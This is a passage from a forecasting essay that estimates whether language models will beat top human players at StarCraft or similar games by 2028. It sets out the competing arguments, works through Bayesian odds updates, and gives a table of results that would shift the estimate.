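No AI system has beaten the world's best players in the full version of one of these games under fair limits. OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in a version limited to 17 heroes, and AlphaStar never beat the best StarCraft player. A language model would therefore have to outperform the best systems built specifically for these games. One leading language model now loses to a middling computer opponent even when the game is paused while it decides what to do.

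Lack of motive is just as big a problem, because a laboratory may stop after its first widely reported wins, as DeepMind and OpenAI did. Two years is also a short time for a project that needs several months of training, a publisher's cooperation and an opponent with time to practise.

An optimist would reply that the 2019 systems show only where their developers stopped. As such projects require less labor, people need less reason to take them on. A project that occupied dozens of researchers in 2019 might take one person and a group of agents in 2028, and a curious employee or a company looking for publicity would then be enough to get it done.

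The two sides disagree mostly about whether language models will soon be able to manage a long training project. For the stricter event, the case for a late date is clearly stronger, because a cheaper training project doesn't help an agent that isn't allowed to train on the game. For the broad event, the two cases are much closer in strength.

### Results that should change the estimate

The size of an update depends on how much more likely a result is if the route will succeed than if it won't:

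new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the route will succeed / chance of it if the route will fail)

Direct play, for example, starts with a 10% chance of success by the end of 2028, or odds of 1 to 9. One result that would change this estimate is a general model winning half its games against a Grandmaster by the end of 2027, without pauses or scripts that do the fighting. The chance of seeing that result is perhaps 80% if direct play is going to succeed by its deadline, and perhaps 20% if it isn't. Seeing it would multiply the odds by four, to 4 to 9, which is a 31% chance. Not seeing it would divide the odds by four, to 1 to 36, which is about a 3% chance. People often forget this second update because no event prompts them to make it.

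The table gives similar rough changes for other results, and the totals start from 52% and 30%. "Stardust" is the best human-written Brood War bot.

| Result | Input that changes | Total if independent | Total if fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory or publisher announces a funded project to train a general model on one of the games | Game-specific training, attempt: 50% to 90% | 68% | 54% |
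| A general model trained on one race and one map beats a professional 5–0 | Game-specific training, attempt to 100% and success to 70% | 79% | 70% |
| Nobody has announced a project by the end of 2027 | Game-specific training, attempt: 50% to 15% | 37% | 24% |
| A model writes a bot in rules that beats Stardust in a long series | Bot writing, success: 40% to 50% | 55% | 30% |
| An agent trains a network by itself that beats Stardust at no more than 264 actions a minute | Bot writing, success: 40% to 70% | 63% | 42% |
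| Bots written in three weeks are hardly better than those written in a day | Bot writing, success: 40% to 20% | 44% | 30% |
| A general model wins half its games against a Grandmaster without pauses | Direct play, success: 10% to 30% | 61% | 30% |
| A fast general model wins most small StarCraft II battles | Direct play, success: 10% to 15% | 54% | 30% |

The first result on battles should come from a test like the one in Ma and colleagues' JEV-Star work, where the combined system won 7 of 105. The fast model alone won three, including two on a map where the combined system won only once. A rise from 7 wins to more than half would be far too large to be luck. It would still change the overall probability very little, because the battles paused for the models and no real opponent adapted to them.

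For the stricter event, the most important news would be a match with a date and published rules. That might raise the chance of a match from 40% to 90%. It might also raise the chance of winning the match from 5% to 15%, because a company would probably test its agent before booking the world's best team. The chance that a match happens and the agent wins would then rise from 2% to about 14%. If an agent instead reached the top 5% of ranked League of Legends players from the screen alone, with no training on the game, that chance would rise from 2% to about 6%.

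The forecast should barely change when a model beats the built-in AI in a game that pauses for it to respond, when a model places higher in a tournament between language models, or when someone issues a challenge on social media with no date or rules.

Several of the results in the table would probably arrive together. A model that can train a network to beat Stardust can probably also write good rules, so a forecaster who sees both results should make only the larger change.
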